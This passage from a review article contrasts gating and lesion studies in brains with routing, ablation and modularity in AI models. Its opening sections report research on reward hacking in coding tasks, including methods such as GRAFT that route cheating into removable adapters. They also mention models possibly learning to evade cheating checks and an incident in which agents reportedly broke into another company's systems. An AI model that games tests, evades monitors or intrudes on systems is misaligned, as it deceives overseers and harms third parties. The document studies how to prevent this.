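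Perfect filtering left the model's existing tendency to cheat in place, while GRAFT apparently reduced it. One explanation, which the study does not test, is that R had to counteract D to reproduce the honest examples, and kept pushing the model towards honesty after D was removed. Ward and colleagues point out that ignoring a user's instruction is not always desirable. Each method had only one training run, and zero cases in 99 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent.

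They report no relearning test. The most realistic one would train the model further by reinforcement learning with a faulty test, since models often go through several rounds of training.

### Trying to do without labelled attempts

An independent researcher's post, *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, tests whether a direction in the model's activations could replace the monitor. The direction is the difference between average activations on cheating and honest code. At first, using it seemed to eliminate cheating in Qwen3-4B, but so did using a direction made from texts about vampires and werewolves. The researcher had inserted ready-made cheating examples to speed up training, and almost any meaningful direction could separate them from the model's own work. Without those examples, none of the directions tested was precise enough for selecting which attempts to route.

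The researcher then started two adapters in opposite directions, hoping that one would attract the cheating without a monitor. The cheating rate was 52.9 per cent with both adapters on and 19.5 per cent with the one meant for cheating removed. But when the starting directions were swapped, the rate after removal was 22 per cent, hardly different for such a small experiment. Most of the drop may therefore be unrelated to the starting direction.

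### Larger training runs

Ward and colleagues chose environments where penalties were known to fail, so their results do not show how often penalties fail in practice. Their monitors in reinforcement learning were simple rules, and nobody has reported testing GRAFT with the kinds of monitor that Wong and colleagues used. The largest model that Ward and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning had 8 billion weights and gave a single reply to each task.

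Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training on a much larger scale, with about 25,000 attempts per batch compared with 1,088 for Qwen3-8B under GRAFT. Many of these attempts were by agents working through coding tasks in several steps. Xiaomi removed leaked solutions from the tasks and had another agent search for loopholes until it could find no more. During training, confirmed cheating received no reward, and the recorded rate of cheating stayed below 2 per cent. That figure excludes any cheating the checks missed, so it cannot show whether the model had learned to evade those checks.

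GRAFT also lets the model keep cheating during training, which matters little in a number game but could be dangerous for an agent with access to real systems. Wong and colleagues note that reward hacking is one suggested explanation for a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ward and colleagues suggest that a developer with several monitors could use some to penalize cheating and others to route it. The penalties could then cover the most dangerous actions, though the model might still learn to take those actions in ways the penalizing monitors miss.

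## How brains gate their circuits, and what silencing one does

People built all the switches described so far into artificial networks. Brains have switches too, in the form of neurons that mainly inhibit other neurons. For more than a century, neuroscientists have damaged or silenced parts of brains to learn what those parts do, and they face many of the same problems as researchers who ablate attention heads.

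A neuron fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike, when the signals it receives push it past a threshold. Excitatory neurons make the cells they connect to more likely to fire, while inhibitory neurons make them less likely to, mostly by releasing a chemical called GABA. The brain gates a circuit largely by changing how much inhibition reaches it.

### Neurons that silence inhibitory neurons

Most inhibitory neurons in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, are interneurons, which connect to nearby cells. They are a minority of cortical neurons, but *GABAergic interneurons in the neocortex* (Tremblay, Lee and Rudy, 2016) describes them as gating the flow of signals.

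Suppose an excitatory neuron fires when its net input reaches 5. A sound supplies 10 units of excitation and interneurons subtract 6, so the net input is 4 and the neuron stays silent. If other cells quieten the interneurons until they subtract only 3, the net input rises to 7 and the neuron fires. Neuroscientists call this reduction in inhibition "disinhibition". It lets the neuron respond to the sound but would not make it fire on its own, because without the sound the net input would be −3.

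Pi, Hangya and colleagues (2013), in *Cortical interneurons that specialize in disinhibitory control*, identified interneurons that do this job. These cells make a molecule called VIP (vasoactive intestinal polypeptide). The researchers used light to make VIP cells fire in awake mice and recorded from single neurons around them. The VIP cells briefly suppressed two other types of interneuron. Most of the suppressed cells were the somatostatin type, which controls the input to excitatory neurons, and some were the parvalbumin type, which controls their output.

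When mice had to tell sounds apart, reward and punishment strongly activated the VIP cells in the auditory cortex. This activation raised the gain of some excitatory neurons, so the same sound produced a larger response. VIP cells can affect behaviour considerably, although *Hearing in Complex Environments* puts them at only 1 to 2 per cent of cortical neurons. It reports that activating them helped mice detect faint visual contrasts, while activating either of the other two types made the mice worse at it.

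This gate seems to act on many regions at once. A 2022 follow-up, *Cortex-wide response mode of VIP-expressing inhibitory neurons by reward and punishment*, reports recordings from 18 cortical regions in 16 mice. Reward and punishment activated most VIP cells across the cortex during early learning, with some differences in timing. Such a signal could alert every region to an important event, but it could not select between seeing and hearing.

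### A gate that chooses between sight and sound

Signals from the eyes and ears reach the cortex through the thalamus, a structure near the centre of the brain. A thin shell of inhibitory neurons, the thalamic reticular nucleus, surrounds much of it. The shell has separate sectors for different senses, according to *Development, organization and plasticity of auditory circuits*, so one sector could dampen vision without affecting hearing. Francis Crick proposed in 1984 that the reticular nucleus works as a "searchlight" for attention.

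Wimmer, Schmitt and colleagues (2015), in *Thalamic control of sensory selection in divided attention*, tested this idea in mice. At the start of each trial, one of two noises told the mouse whether to follow a light or a sound. The mouse held its snout in a port for 500 to 700 milliseconds. Then a light and a sound pointed to different sides, and only the side given by the correct sense held a reward. The researchers briefly silenced one region at a time, either during the wait or while the light and sound were on:

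| Region silenced | During the wait | During the light and sound |
|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal cortex | More errors on both kinds of trial | No clear effect |
| Visual cortex | No clear effect | More errors on light trials |
| Visual thalamus | More errors, mainly on light trials | More errors, mainly on light trials |

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, helps control behaviour according to current goals. Silencing it had no effect on a simpler task that used only lights. The mice could therefore still see and respond without it, but they had lost the ability to select the right signal. Silencing the visual cortex did impair the simpler task, raising the brightness the mice needed from 50 to 70 per cent of the maximum.

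Recordings from 138 neurons in the visual sector of the reticular nucleus suggested how the selection works. These neurons tended to fire less while the mouse waited for a light and more while it waited for a sound. The difference disappeared when the researchers silenced the prefrontal cortex.

Wimmer and colleagues then made neurons in the visual sector fire, and the mice made more errors on light trials, as expected if these neurons suppress vision. Silencing the neurons mainly caused errors on sound trials, presumably because the mice could no longer ignore the light. Each experiment used only three mice, but general disruption doesn't easily explain why opposite interventions had opposite effects. The researchers also measured chloride inside cells of the visual thalamus, which rises when GABA inhibits them. A flash of light caused more inhibition when the mouse was attending to sound,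 and silencing the reticular nucleus removed this difference.

Training can also affect what the thalamus responds to. Petty and Bruno (2024), in *Attentional modulation of secondary somatosensory and visual thalamus of mice*, trained some mice to respond to touch and ignore vision, and others to do the reverse. In the first group, a secondary thalamic region for touch responded strongly to touch and hardly at all to visual stimuli. The pattern was different in the second group.

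### The basal ganglia as a gate to working memory

The basal ganglia are clusters of neurons beneath the cortex. Their output neurons normally fire all the time and so keep parts of the thalamus inhibited. When certain neurons in the striatum, the input stage of the basal ganglia, fire, they inhibit those output neurons. The thalamus is then free to excite the cortex:

striatum inhibits output neurons → output neurons stop inhibiting the thalamus → thalamus excites the cortex

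This is disinhibition again, on a larger scale. Neuroscientists first used it to explain how an animal starts one movement and holds back others. A widely used theory extends it to working memory, the ability to keep something in mind for a short time. Working memory has to hold an item despite distractions but also replace it when something more useful comes along. In simplified form, the theory describes the contents m of one small patch of prefrontal cortex as

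m(new) = g × input + (1 − g) × m(old)

where g is 1 if the basal ganglia open the gate and 0 if they keep it closed. Someone remembering a phone number needs g to stay at 0 while other people talk, and to become 1 when a friend corrects a digit. Different patches can have different gates, so one item can change while others stay the same. The theory also explains how the gate learns its timing: dopamine released after a success strengthens the striatal activity that opened the gate.

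Fujimoto and Hasegawa (2023), in *Reversible inhibition of the basal ganglia prolongs repetitive vocalization*, silenced this kind of circuit in Bengalese finches. They used drugs to inhibit Area X, part of the basal ganglia, and LMAN, a cortical area in the same loop. The birds repeated syllables for longer, but their choice of what to sing next hardly changed. This is consistent with the circuit helping to end one action and move on to another. The experiment does not test the theory of working memory, and the researchers could not rule out that the drugs had spread to neighbouring areas.

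### Chemicals that change how a whole circuit works

Neuromodulators are chemicals such as dopamine, acetylcholine and noradrenaline. They mostly adjust how readily neurons respond, rather than passing a specific signal from one cell to the next. Small groups of neurons can release them over large areas of the brain, so the same circuit can behave differently in a sleeping, alert or frightened animal.

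In *Blocking Opioid Receptors in a Songbird Cortical Region Modulates the Acoustic Features*, Kumar, Mohapatra and colleagues (2020) infused naloxone into LMAN, a cortical region, in adult male zebra finches. Naloxone blocks the receptors through which the brain's own opioids act. Every dose reduced the number of songs the males directed at females, but only doses of 100 and 200 nanograms per millilitre changed how the songs sounded. At the other doses, the birds kept their singing skill but used it less, so a researcher who only counted songs could have mistaken the effect for damage to the skill.

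Neuromodulators can also act through interneurons. *Progress and challenges for understanding the function of cortical microcircuits in auditory processing* reports that the hormone oxytocin can activate both parvalbumin and somatostatin cells in the auditory cortex, which probably helps mother mice respond more sharply to their pups' calls. VIP cells also receive strong neuromodulator input, so they can take part in more than one kind of gating.

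### Four ways to silence a region

Experimenters have to choose between methods that differ greatly in how long they last:

| Method | How it works | Duration | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Surgery, a toxin or an electric current destroys the cells | Permanent | The brain may change before the test |
| Cooling | Chilled fluid runs through an implanted device until nearby neurons stop signalling | Minutes, until the tissue warms up | Neighbouring tissue cools too |
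| Drugs | A substance such as muscimol, which imitates GABA, inhibits the neurons | Often hours | The drug can spread |
| Light (optogenetics) | Neurons with an added light-sensitive protein switch on or off when light reaches them | Milliseconds to minutes | Light and heat can have effects of their own |

Optogenetics can silence a brain region indirectly. In Wimmer and colleagues' mice, only inhibitory neurons carried the light-sensitive protein, so light made them fire and suppress the excitatory neurons around them. The method was fast enough to target a wait of about half a second separately from the stimulus that followed.

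Whichever method experimenters use, they can learn little from one impaired task. Suppose silencing region A harms speech but not memory for faces. The speech test may just be harder, so any brain damage would affect it first. A double dissociation adds a region B with the opposite pattern, where silencing it harms memory for faces but not speech. Difficulty alone cannot explain both results, because the speech test would have to be both harder and easier than the face test. The prefrontal and visual cortex in the table of mouse results form a similar pair, although they differ in when the mice need them rather than in which ability they support.

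A double dissociation shows that the two regions contribute differently to the two tasks. Both regions may still take part in both tasks, and neither has to contain an entire ability.

### A skill that survived permanent damage but not brief silencing

*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) found that temporarily switching off a brain region in rats and songbirds harmed a skill more than destroying the region did. If the region mattered for the skill, destroying it should have done at least as much harm.

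The rats had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and each did it with its own precise sequence of movements. *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill* (Kawai, Markman and colleagues, 2015) had already shown that rats could still perform this skill after their motor cortex was destroyed. Otchy and colleagues then injected muscimol into the motor cortex of five trained rats, on the side that controls the preferred paw. The drug affected far less tissue than the earlier lesions had destroyed, yet far fewer presses came within 20 per cent of the target interval, and the paw movements lost their usual form. One rat was impaired even at the lowest dose. The researchers later destroyed its motor cortex, and ten days after that it performed as well as before.

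Stimulating the motor cortex with light also disrupted the skill in five rats, even though the same stimulation caused no visible movement at rest. Both kinds of interference seemed to disturb downstream circuits that could produce the skill without the motor cortex.

The researchers could test this explanation in zebra finches because the circuits for song are better known. An area called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, which is essential for the timing of song. When Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on both sides in five birds, the birds resumed singing two days later, and their songs were much the same as before. When they injected muscimol into Nif in five other birds, the songs degraded within about 20 minutes and resembled those of birds without an HVC. The same dose injected 300 to 500 micrometres above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, which makes it unlikely that the drug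 had disrupted song by leaking into HVC.

The two days of silence after the lesion turned out to be important. In another experiment, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current while recording from HVC, and succeeded in 4 of 11 birds. HVC's activity between songs dropped sharply, then recovered with a time constant of about 3.4 hours:

share of the loss remaining after t hours ≈ exp(−t / 3.4)

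About 37 per cent of the loss would remain after 3.4 hours, and less than 0.1 per cent after a day. Some of the first songs after the lesion were badly degraded, but the songs were back to normal by the second day, and HVC's activity during song was back to normal by the third. The more of Nif a lesion destroyed, the more HVC's activity changed, with correlations of about 0.9 in magnitude.

Otchy and colleagues suggest that the rats and the birds with lesions on both sides recovered through homeostasis, the tendency of neurons to return to their usual level of activity. Practice cannot explain the recovery, because these animals had not performed the skill in the meantime. Suppose an HVC neuron needs an input of 10 to fire, and receives 8 from the previous neuron in a chain and 3 from Nif. Without Nif it receives only 8, so the chain stops there. If the neuron's threshold then drifts down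 to 7, the chain works again. A computer model with adjustments of this kind reproduced the recovery.

The mechanism is therefore fairly well supported in finches but still a conjecture in rats. Brief silencing is still useful despite this result, because it shows what happens when a working circuit suddenly loses an input, while a lesion shows what the animal can do once the rest of the brain has adjusted. Reardon (2015), in *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, quotes the optogenetics pioneer Karl Deisseroth as unsurprised that permanent and temporary manipulations have different effects, since the brain works on several time scales.

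Wimmer and colleagues also relied on brief silencing, so the same doubt applies to their study. Their task with only lights removes part of the doubt, because the visual pathway still worked when they silenced the prefrontal cortex. But the choice between light and sound could have depended on some other circuit that the silencing disturbed.

### Loss of function far from the damage

What happened to HVC is an example of diaschisis, the loss of function in an intact region after damage elsewhere. The neurologist Constantin von Monakow introduced the term in 1914 to help explain why patients often improve in the days and weeks after a stroke. Some early symptoms come from regions that survived but lost an input, and these regions can recover.

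Diaschisis can be hard to tell apart from the ordinary consequences of an injury. If an arm becomes weak, the neurons that help to move it may fire less just because the animal moves it less. *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex after Brain Injury* (2021) reports that after an injury elsewhere in monkeys' brains, activity fell in the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, on the same side as the injury. The fall was greater when the monkeys moved the unaffected arm, whose muscles were as active as before, so weaker movement cannot explain that part of the change.

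Recovery can take far longer than it did after the loss of Nif. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* (2023), researchers permanently muted a large fraction of the inhibitory neurons in HVC itself. The birds' songs were badly disrupted for 30 to 90 days before they became highly similar to the originals, although two measures of HVC's activity were still abnormal at that point.

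The result of a lesion experiment therefore depends on when the experimenter tests the animal. An experimenter who tests it an hour after the lesion may attribute functions of neighbouring regions to the missing one, and by a month later may overlook functions the missing region used to perform because other regions have taken them over.

### Repair through the other hemisphere

Some recovery takes much less than a day. In a common experiment on the mouse premotor cortex, a mouse feels an object with its whiskers, waits for just over a second, and then licks to the left or right depending on where the object was. During the wait, many premotor neurons fire in a pattern that predicts which way the mouse will lick.

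Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, used light to silence much of the premotor cortex in one hemisphere while mice were planning a movement. After the silencing, the network quickly restored the activity pattern for the planned movement. When the researchers silenced both hemispheres, the neurons' preference for one movement over the other did not come back, so the silenced side must have recovered the plan from the other side in the first experiment. They also cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the hemispheres, and found that each side could maintain planning activity on its own.

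This is a clearer case of backup than most self-repair in language models, because the experimenters identified the second copy and showed that recovery failed without it. But the plan comes back after the silencing ends. In related experiments, mice whose premotor cortex was silenced on one side during the wait were more likely to lick towards that side, so the intact hemisphere did not fully compensate during the silencing.

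When an area in one hemisphere is silenced repeatedly, the other hemisphere can take on more of that area's function. In *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex* (2019), researchers suppressed an eye-movement area on one side of the brain in mice. On the first day, the mice could hardly look in the direction that the area controls. On later days, the same suppression had much less effect, and neurons in the opposite hemisphere had begun to represent that direction. The suppression destroyed no tissue, so this recovery did not need the inflammation and other reactions that follow an injury.

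A brain area's backup can be a different structure rather than the matching area in the other hemisphere. *Methods matter*, a guide to silencing experiments in animals, describes two structures that can each trigger rapid eye movements, the frontal eye field in the cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain. Permanent damage to either one causes only a temporary problem, but damage to both causes a lasting one. Silencing a few cells can also bring neighbouring cells into use. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment in which Trouche and colleagues marked the 6 per cent of neurons in one part of the hippocampus that had been active in a place where mice received cocaine. When they silenced these cells with light, a different group that had been quiet became active, and the mice lost their preference for the place.

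### Lesioning a microprocessor

Conclusions from lesions are difficult to check because nobody knows the right answers for a brain. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the standard methods on a machine that engineers fully understand. They used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors in the processor of an early Atari games console, and treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the processor's behaviours.

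They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of 1,565 others made no difference. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two of the games.

The processor's transistors carry out simple operations such as adding two digits, and none is dedicated to a particular game. A transistor can still appear specific to one game if none of the other games tested needs it while starting up. By the usual reasoning, a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong and another needed only for Space Invaders would form a perfect double dissociation, but Jonas and Kording warn that the pattern is unlikely to hold for other games.

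Recording from the transistors was misleading too. Five of them switched at rates closely related to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none had a direct role in setting it. The relation probably came from differences between stages of the game.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain differs from a processor. Neurons are noisier and more varied than transistors, and a large mammal's brain is in many ways far more specialised than the chip. This specialisation is a real objection to their comparison, because a processor is built to run any program and uses the same adders and memory circuits for every game, whereas a visual cortex does not become an auditory cortex when the animal starts to listen. But the processor cannot reorganise itself after damage, which should make its lesions easier to interpret than a brain's.

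The size of the lesion also matters. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014), a parable, imagines a neuropsychologist who examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She compares those with faulty displays and correctly concludes that the video card is necessary for the display. Jonas and Kording accept that removing an entire graphics chip might roughly separate functions, but they do not think this amounts to understanding how the machine works. They suggest they would have learned more from lesions if the processor had repeated a single operation.

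Their result is a bigger problem for explaining a system by its lesions than for predicting what will stop working. Disabling those 1,560 transistors does stop all three games, but the effect on a fourth game would have to be tested.

### How modular is the cortex?

Language provides some of the best evidence for specialised networks. In most people, a set of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes responds strongly when they read or listen to sentences, and much less when they do arithmetic, hear music or hold numbers in mind. Damage to these areas can leave people unable to produce or understand sentences, yet some people with severe language loss can still calculate and solve logical problems. Neuroscientists who favour specialised networks therefore argue that language is separate from much of thinking, even though people constantly use the two together.

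These networks do not fit the simplest picture of a module, in which one small patch of tissue does one job. The language areas are spread over two lobes, and their positions differ between people. Averaging many people's scans by location can therefore mix language areas with neighbours that do something else, making the cortex look less specialised than it is.

One argument that brain function is distributed is that many regions contribute to even a simple act. *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action in mice* (2017) reports that silencing two motor areas together impaired a learned task more than silencing either one alone, even when the light used to silence them was weaker. Planning a movement also involves regions outside the cortex. In *Cerebellar Contribution to Preparatory Activity in Motor Neocortex* (2019), disturbing the cerebellum, at the back of the brain,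 changed planning activity in the premotor cortex. The activity returned soon after the disturbance ended, even when the researchers disturbed both sides of the cerebellum, so some other region had probably kept the information.

Neurons within a region also differ from one another. Jonas and Kording point out that even the primary visual cortex, one of the most thoroughly studied areas, contains cells with very different responses. They call the localization of function "only a very rough approximation".

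Much of this evidence is compatible with specialised networks, because the two sides often measure different things. An area can respond almost only to language and still be one of many that a conversation requires. Losing it would end the conversation, but so might losing the areas for hearing or for moving the mouth. A region can also take part in a behaviour without being necessary for it, as the motor cortex apparently does in a well-practised rat.

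A region's importance can also change with the demands of a task. Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024), in *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution depends on demands for flexibility*, compared rats that had repeatedly practised a single sequence of three movements with rats that had to follow changing cues. How much the rats relied on their motor cortex depended on how flexible they had to be. A map of the cortex that assigned "movement sequences" to one region would therefore be accurate for only some of these rats.

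## Brain-like gates and modules in artificial networks

Brains may have specialised parts partly because neural activity uses a lot of energy. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, put it at roughly 20 per cent of the body's total. Using a separate small group of neurons for each kind of task saves energy by keeping most of the others quiet. An ordinary artificial network saves no energy this way, yet specialised groups also form in some of these networks, so energy cannot be the reason there. Han and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Yang and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks on many tasks and found sets of units that were each active in only one task.

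### Clusters that carry out one operation

A recurrent network keeps a vector of activity, h, and updates it at every time step:

h(t+1) = f(W h(t) + U x(t))

Here x(t) is the current input, W and U are weights, and f is a nonlinear function. Because h feeds back into itself, the network can retain information about an input after that input ends.

Researchers often train such networks on a set of 15 tasks described in *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*. One group of inputs specifies the task, four noisy channels carry the stimulus, and a last input signals when to hold still. *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation* describes some of these tasks, in which the stimulus is an angle. Once the hold signal ends, the network must report the same angle ("Pro" tasks) or the opposite one ("Anti" tasks). In the memory versions, the angle disappears before the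 hold signal ends.

Driscoll and colleagues (2024) found in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* that these networks reuse patterns of changing activity, called motifs, across tasks. One motif produces the response after a delay, a step that every task with a delayed response needs. Suppose the network's state h has two entries and the output equals the first. While waiting, the network can store 0.8 in the second entry, so h is (0, 0.8) and the output is 0. When the hold signal ends, the motif turns h into (0.8, 0), and the output becomes 0.8.

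Lesioning the cluster of units behind this motif impaired performance only on tasks with a delayed response. In two memory tasks, the lesion disrupted the network's activity during the response but not while the angle was present. Lesioning another cluster, which was most active in Anti tasks, hardly changed the activity in Pro tasks.

The clusters therefore correspond more closely to operations, such as holding back an answer, than to whole tasks, though even this correspondence can depend on the input. In *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks*, researchers lesioned clusters in a network of 256 neurons and also ran it with only one cluster active. They found that a cluster's importance for the same task could differ considerably between two kinds of input.

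How much a network separates its tasks seems to depend on what they require. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* trained 20 networks on five decision tasks. Activity for four of the tasks largely overlapped. Activity for the fifth, which presented information in sequence and so needed working memory, lay along directions almost at right angles to the rest.

Recordings from mice suggest that brains reuse operations too. In *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, mice had to remember one stimulus during a wait, compare it with another, and then wait again before responding. The same directions of activity in the prefrontal cortex held the stimulus during the first wait and the planned response during the second. Silencing that activity to remove the memory of the stimulus might also remove the planned response.

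### A different set of units for each task

A network that learns tasks one after another tends to forget the earlier ones, because each new task changes weights that the old tasks relied on. In 2018, Masse, Grant and Freedman tried to reduce this catastrophic forgetting with context-dependent gating. *Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory networks* (2025) explains that a cue from outside the network identifies the current task and leaves only a sparse set of units active. The sets for different tasks overlap only partly.

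A simple calculation shows the benefit and its limit. Suppose that each task uses a random fifth of the units. A connection works only if the units at both ends are on, so a new task uses, and may overwrite, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of an old task's connections. The share that n new tasks leave untouched is

0.96ⁿ

The share of connections not yet overwritten is 69 per cent after nine new tasks but only 2 per cent after 99, so gating slows overwriting but cannot stop it over a long series of tasks. Perhaps for this reason, gating performed poorly by itself. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) reports this result, and also that gating beat other approaches when combined with synaptic intelligence, a method that estimates how much each weight matters to earlier tasks and penalizes changes to the important ones.

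Gating by task also requires an outside cue to identify the task. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) notes that such methods often assume this information is always available, and that inferring the task from the input has proved difficult. For access control, however, an outside cue is an advantage. Huang and Singh's private experts depend on one so that nothing in a prompt can open the gate.

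But a gate that protects old tasks does not necessarily confine what the network learned for each task to that task's units. In the example, any two tasks share a fifth of their units, so some of what the network learned for a blocked task could remain available to the others.

### The neuroscientists' language test

Neuroscientists find a person's language areas with a test called a localizer. They scan the brain while the person reads sentences and then lists of made-up words, and mark the places that respond more to the sentences. In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues gave language models the same kind of test, with 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 made-up words.

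The researchers treated each entry of the residual stream after each layer as a unit, so a Llama model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per layer has 131,072 units. They ranked the units by how reliably each was more active for sentences, then ablated the highest-ranking ones in ten models.

Ablating 0.125 per cent of the units, 164 in that Llama model, lowered scores on three language tests. The effect was 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 when the same number of random units were ablated. With 1 per cent of the units ablated, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when as many random units were ablated.

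The selected units also behaved somewhat like the brain's language areas. They responded more to ordinary language than to equations or computer code, and small sets of them predicted recordings from people's language areas better than randomly chosen units did.

Unlike many people with damage to their language areas, who can still calculate, the models could not do any task given in words once their language units were ablated. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge this difference and point out that these models receive all their input as text. A model that also accepts images would allow a fairer test. In an article from EPFL, the Swiss university where the work was partly done, AlKhamissi asks whether such a model could still identify objects or reason mathematically from a picture after losing its language units.

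Localizers for other abilities worked less well. The one for reasoning compared hard with easy arithmetic, and the one for social inference compared stories about people's false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Ablating the units they selected had the expected effect in only three of ten models for reasoning and four of ten for social inference.

Narrower parts of language can be easier to find. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that ablating key neurons for a part of speech in Llama 3 changed the part of speech in 46.3 per cent of cases for verbs and 59.2 per cent for adjectives. Ablating random neurons changed it in less than 5 per cent of cases.

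### Four kinds of thinking in larger models

In August 2026, Han and colleagues published a broader test on six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They used 46 tasks in four domains, each of which neuroscientists associate with a different brain network. They paired each problem with a nearly identical one that had a different answer, such as 86 + 15 with 86 + 16. They then estimated how much the answer depended on each MLP neuron, using a gradient shortcut like the one Li and Subramani used to find circuits.

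The researchers kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task. On average, two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9 per cent of these neurons, and two tasks from different domains shared 3.0 per cent. An algorithm that grouped the tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four domains.

They then ablated each task's neurons and tested the model on all the other tasks, which made 2,070 pairs per model. The ablation replaced the neurons' activations with those from the alternative problem, though zeros and averages gave similar results. Because every set contained the same share of neurons, the sets for other domains served as matched controls:

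| Domain of the ablated neurons | Number of tasks | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the domain | Fall in accuracy on other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 20 | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is much clearer evidence for separate kinds of reasoning than the localizers gave, but it is hard to say why. The reason could be the larger models or the method, which selected neurons the answer depended on rather than units that were merely more active. The result also agrees with Li and Subramani's finding that circuits made of neurons are far more specific than circuits made of heads and whole MLP blocks.

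The language results seem to contradict *The LLM Language Network*, in which losing the language units ruined everything, but the two studies removed different things. Han and colleagues chose neurons that distinguish, for example, a singular subject from a plural one, and without them the models made grammatical errors but mostly still reasoned well. AlKhamissi and colleagues chose entries of the residual stream that distinguish sentences from gibberish, and ablating such an entry also deletes whatever earlier layers had written there. So "language units" can mean the parts a model needs for correct grammar or the parts it needs to process text at all.

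Tasks in one domain also tend to share vocabulary, which could produce some of the overlap, but Han and colleagues found that similarity between prompts did not fully explain it. GPT-2, an older model that could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from the rest but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other. Similar answers could still explain some of the overlap, since many of the formal tasks end in a number. The link to the brain is also partly an assumption, because nobody has scanned people doing many of these tasks.

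### Experts named after brain networks

Modules can also be trained deliberately. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2025) turned small pretrained models into mixtures of four experts per layer, called Language, Logic, Social and World. The first three are based on the brain networks for language, solving demanding problems and understanding other people. The World expert is based on the default mode network, which is active when people remember or imagine events.

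The researchers trained the model in three stages:

1. They trained only the experts, on 3,055 examples with written-out reasoning. GPT-4o labelled each phrase, and the label decided which expert processed it.
2. They froze the experts and trained the router on the same examples.
3. They trained the whole model on a large set of general instructions, without any labels to keep the experts apart.

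The experts kept their roles through the third stage. A version that began with general-purpose experts tended to score lower, although it received the same instructions in that stage.

The researchers then removed one expert at a time. Removing Logic greatly reduced scores on two mathematics tests. Removing Social slightly raised them, so the loss from removing Logic did not come simply from having one expert fewer. The loss may partly reflect how often each expert runs, because the router sends most mathematical text to Logic and little to Social.

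Other results were less clear-cut. On a varied set of reasoning problems, removing the World expert also hurt performance on the social questions. Removing the Language expert reduced most scores to about chance, but did less damage on the test made up largely of mathematical expressions. The brain localizers picked out mostly the Language and Logic experts, as intended, but the social localizer did not pick out the Social expert, possibly because it used only ten pairs of stories.

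The original experiments used models with about a billion weights. The conference version, *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), adds a model with 3 billion, in which removing Logic and Social had the same effects on mathematics as in the smaller models. It also reports that the models' choices in classic psychology experiments were closer to people's than those of comparable models without brain-like experts.

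### Brains and artificial networks compared

| | Brains | Artificial networks |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the gate | Other neurons, depending on goals, rewards and alertness | A trained router, or a switch that the developer controls |
| Graded or all-or-none | Mostly graded, since inhibition can weaken a response by any amount | Either: a blocked expert adds nothing, but a switch can also be half on |
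| Speed | Milliseconds for inhibition, often much longer for neuromodulators | Immediate; a router chooses again for every token in every layer |
| Cost of wiring | Long fibres take up space and energy, which favours local modules | Distance costs nothing unless training penalizes it |
| Compensation for loss | Backups act quickly, and neurons and connections change over hours to months | Later layers may compensate at once, but the weights change only with more training |
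| Recording | A sample of the neurons | Every weight and activation |
| Restoring | Temporary silencing wears off, but a lesion is permanent | Exact, from a stored copy |

The modules that Han and colleagues found are sets of neurons with no equivalent of a patch of cortex, because neurons within a transformer layer have no positions relative to one another. The four sets were mostly in the same middle and late layers, with language neurons in the early layers as well. The result therefore does not test whether the need to limit wiring explains why the brain puts specialised neurons close together.

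Brains also keep learning after an injury. Han and colleagues mention children who lose a whole hemisphere to epilepsy surgery and can still develop nearly normal abilities. A language model with frozen weights does not recover from damage, however many prompts it processes. The nearest equivalent to recovery is a relearning test, which a developer can schedule, limit or leave out.

The resemblance between routers and the brain's gates is mostly superficial. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025) compares mixture-of-experts models to a brain whose specialised regions work together. But the gate in the mouse attention experiments followed the animal's goal, while routers exist to save computation. Ordinary training doesn't push a router to send all virology text to one expert, so blocking an expert restricts a function only if further training has tied that function to that expert.

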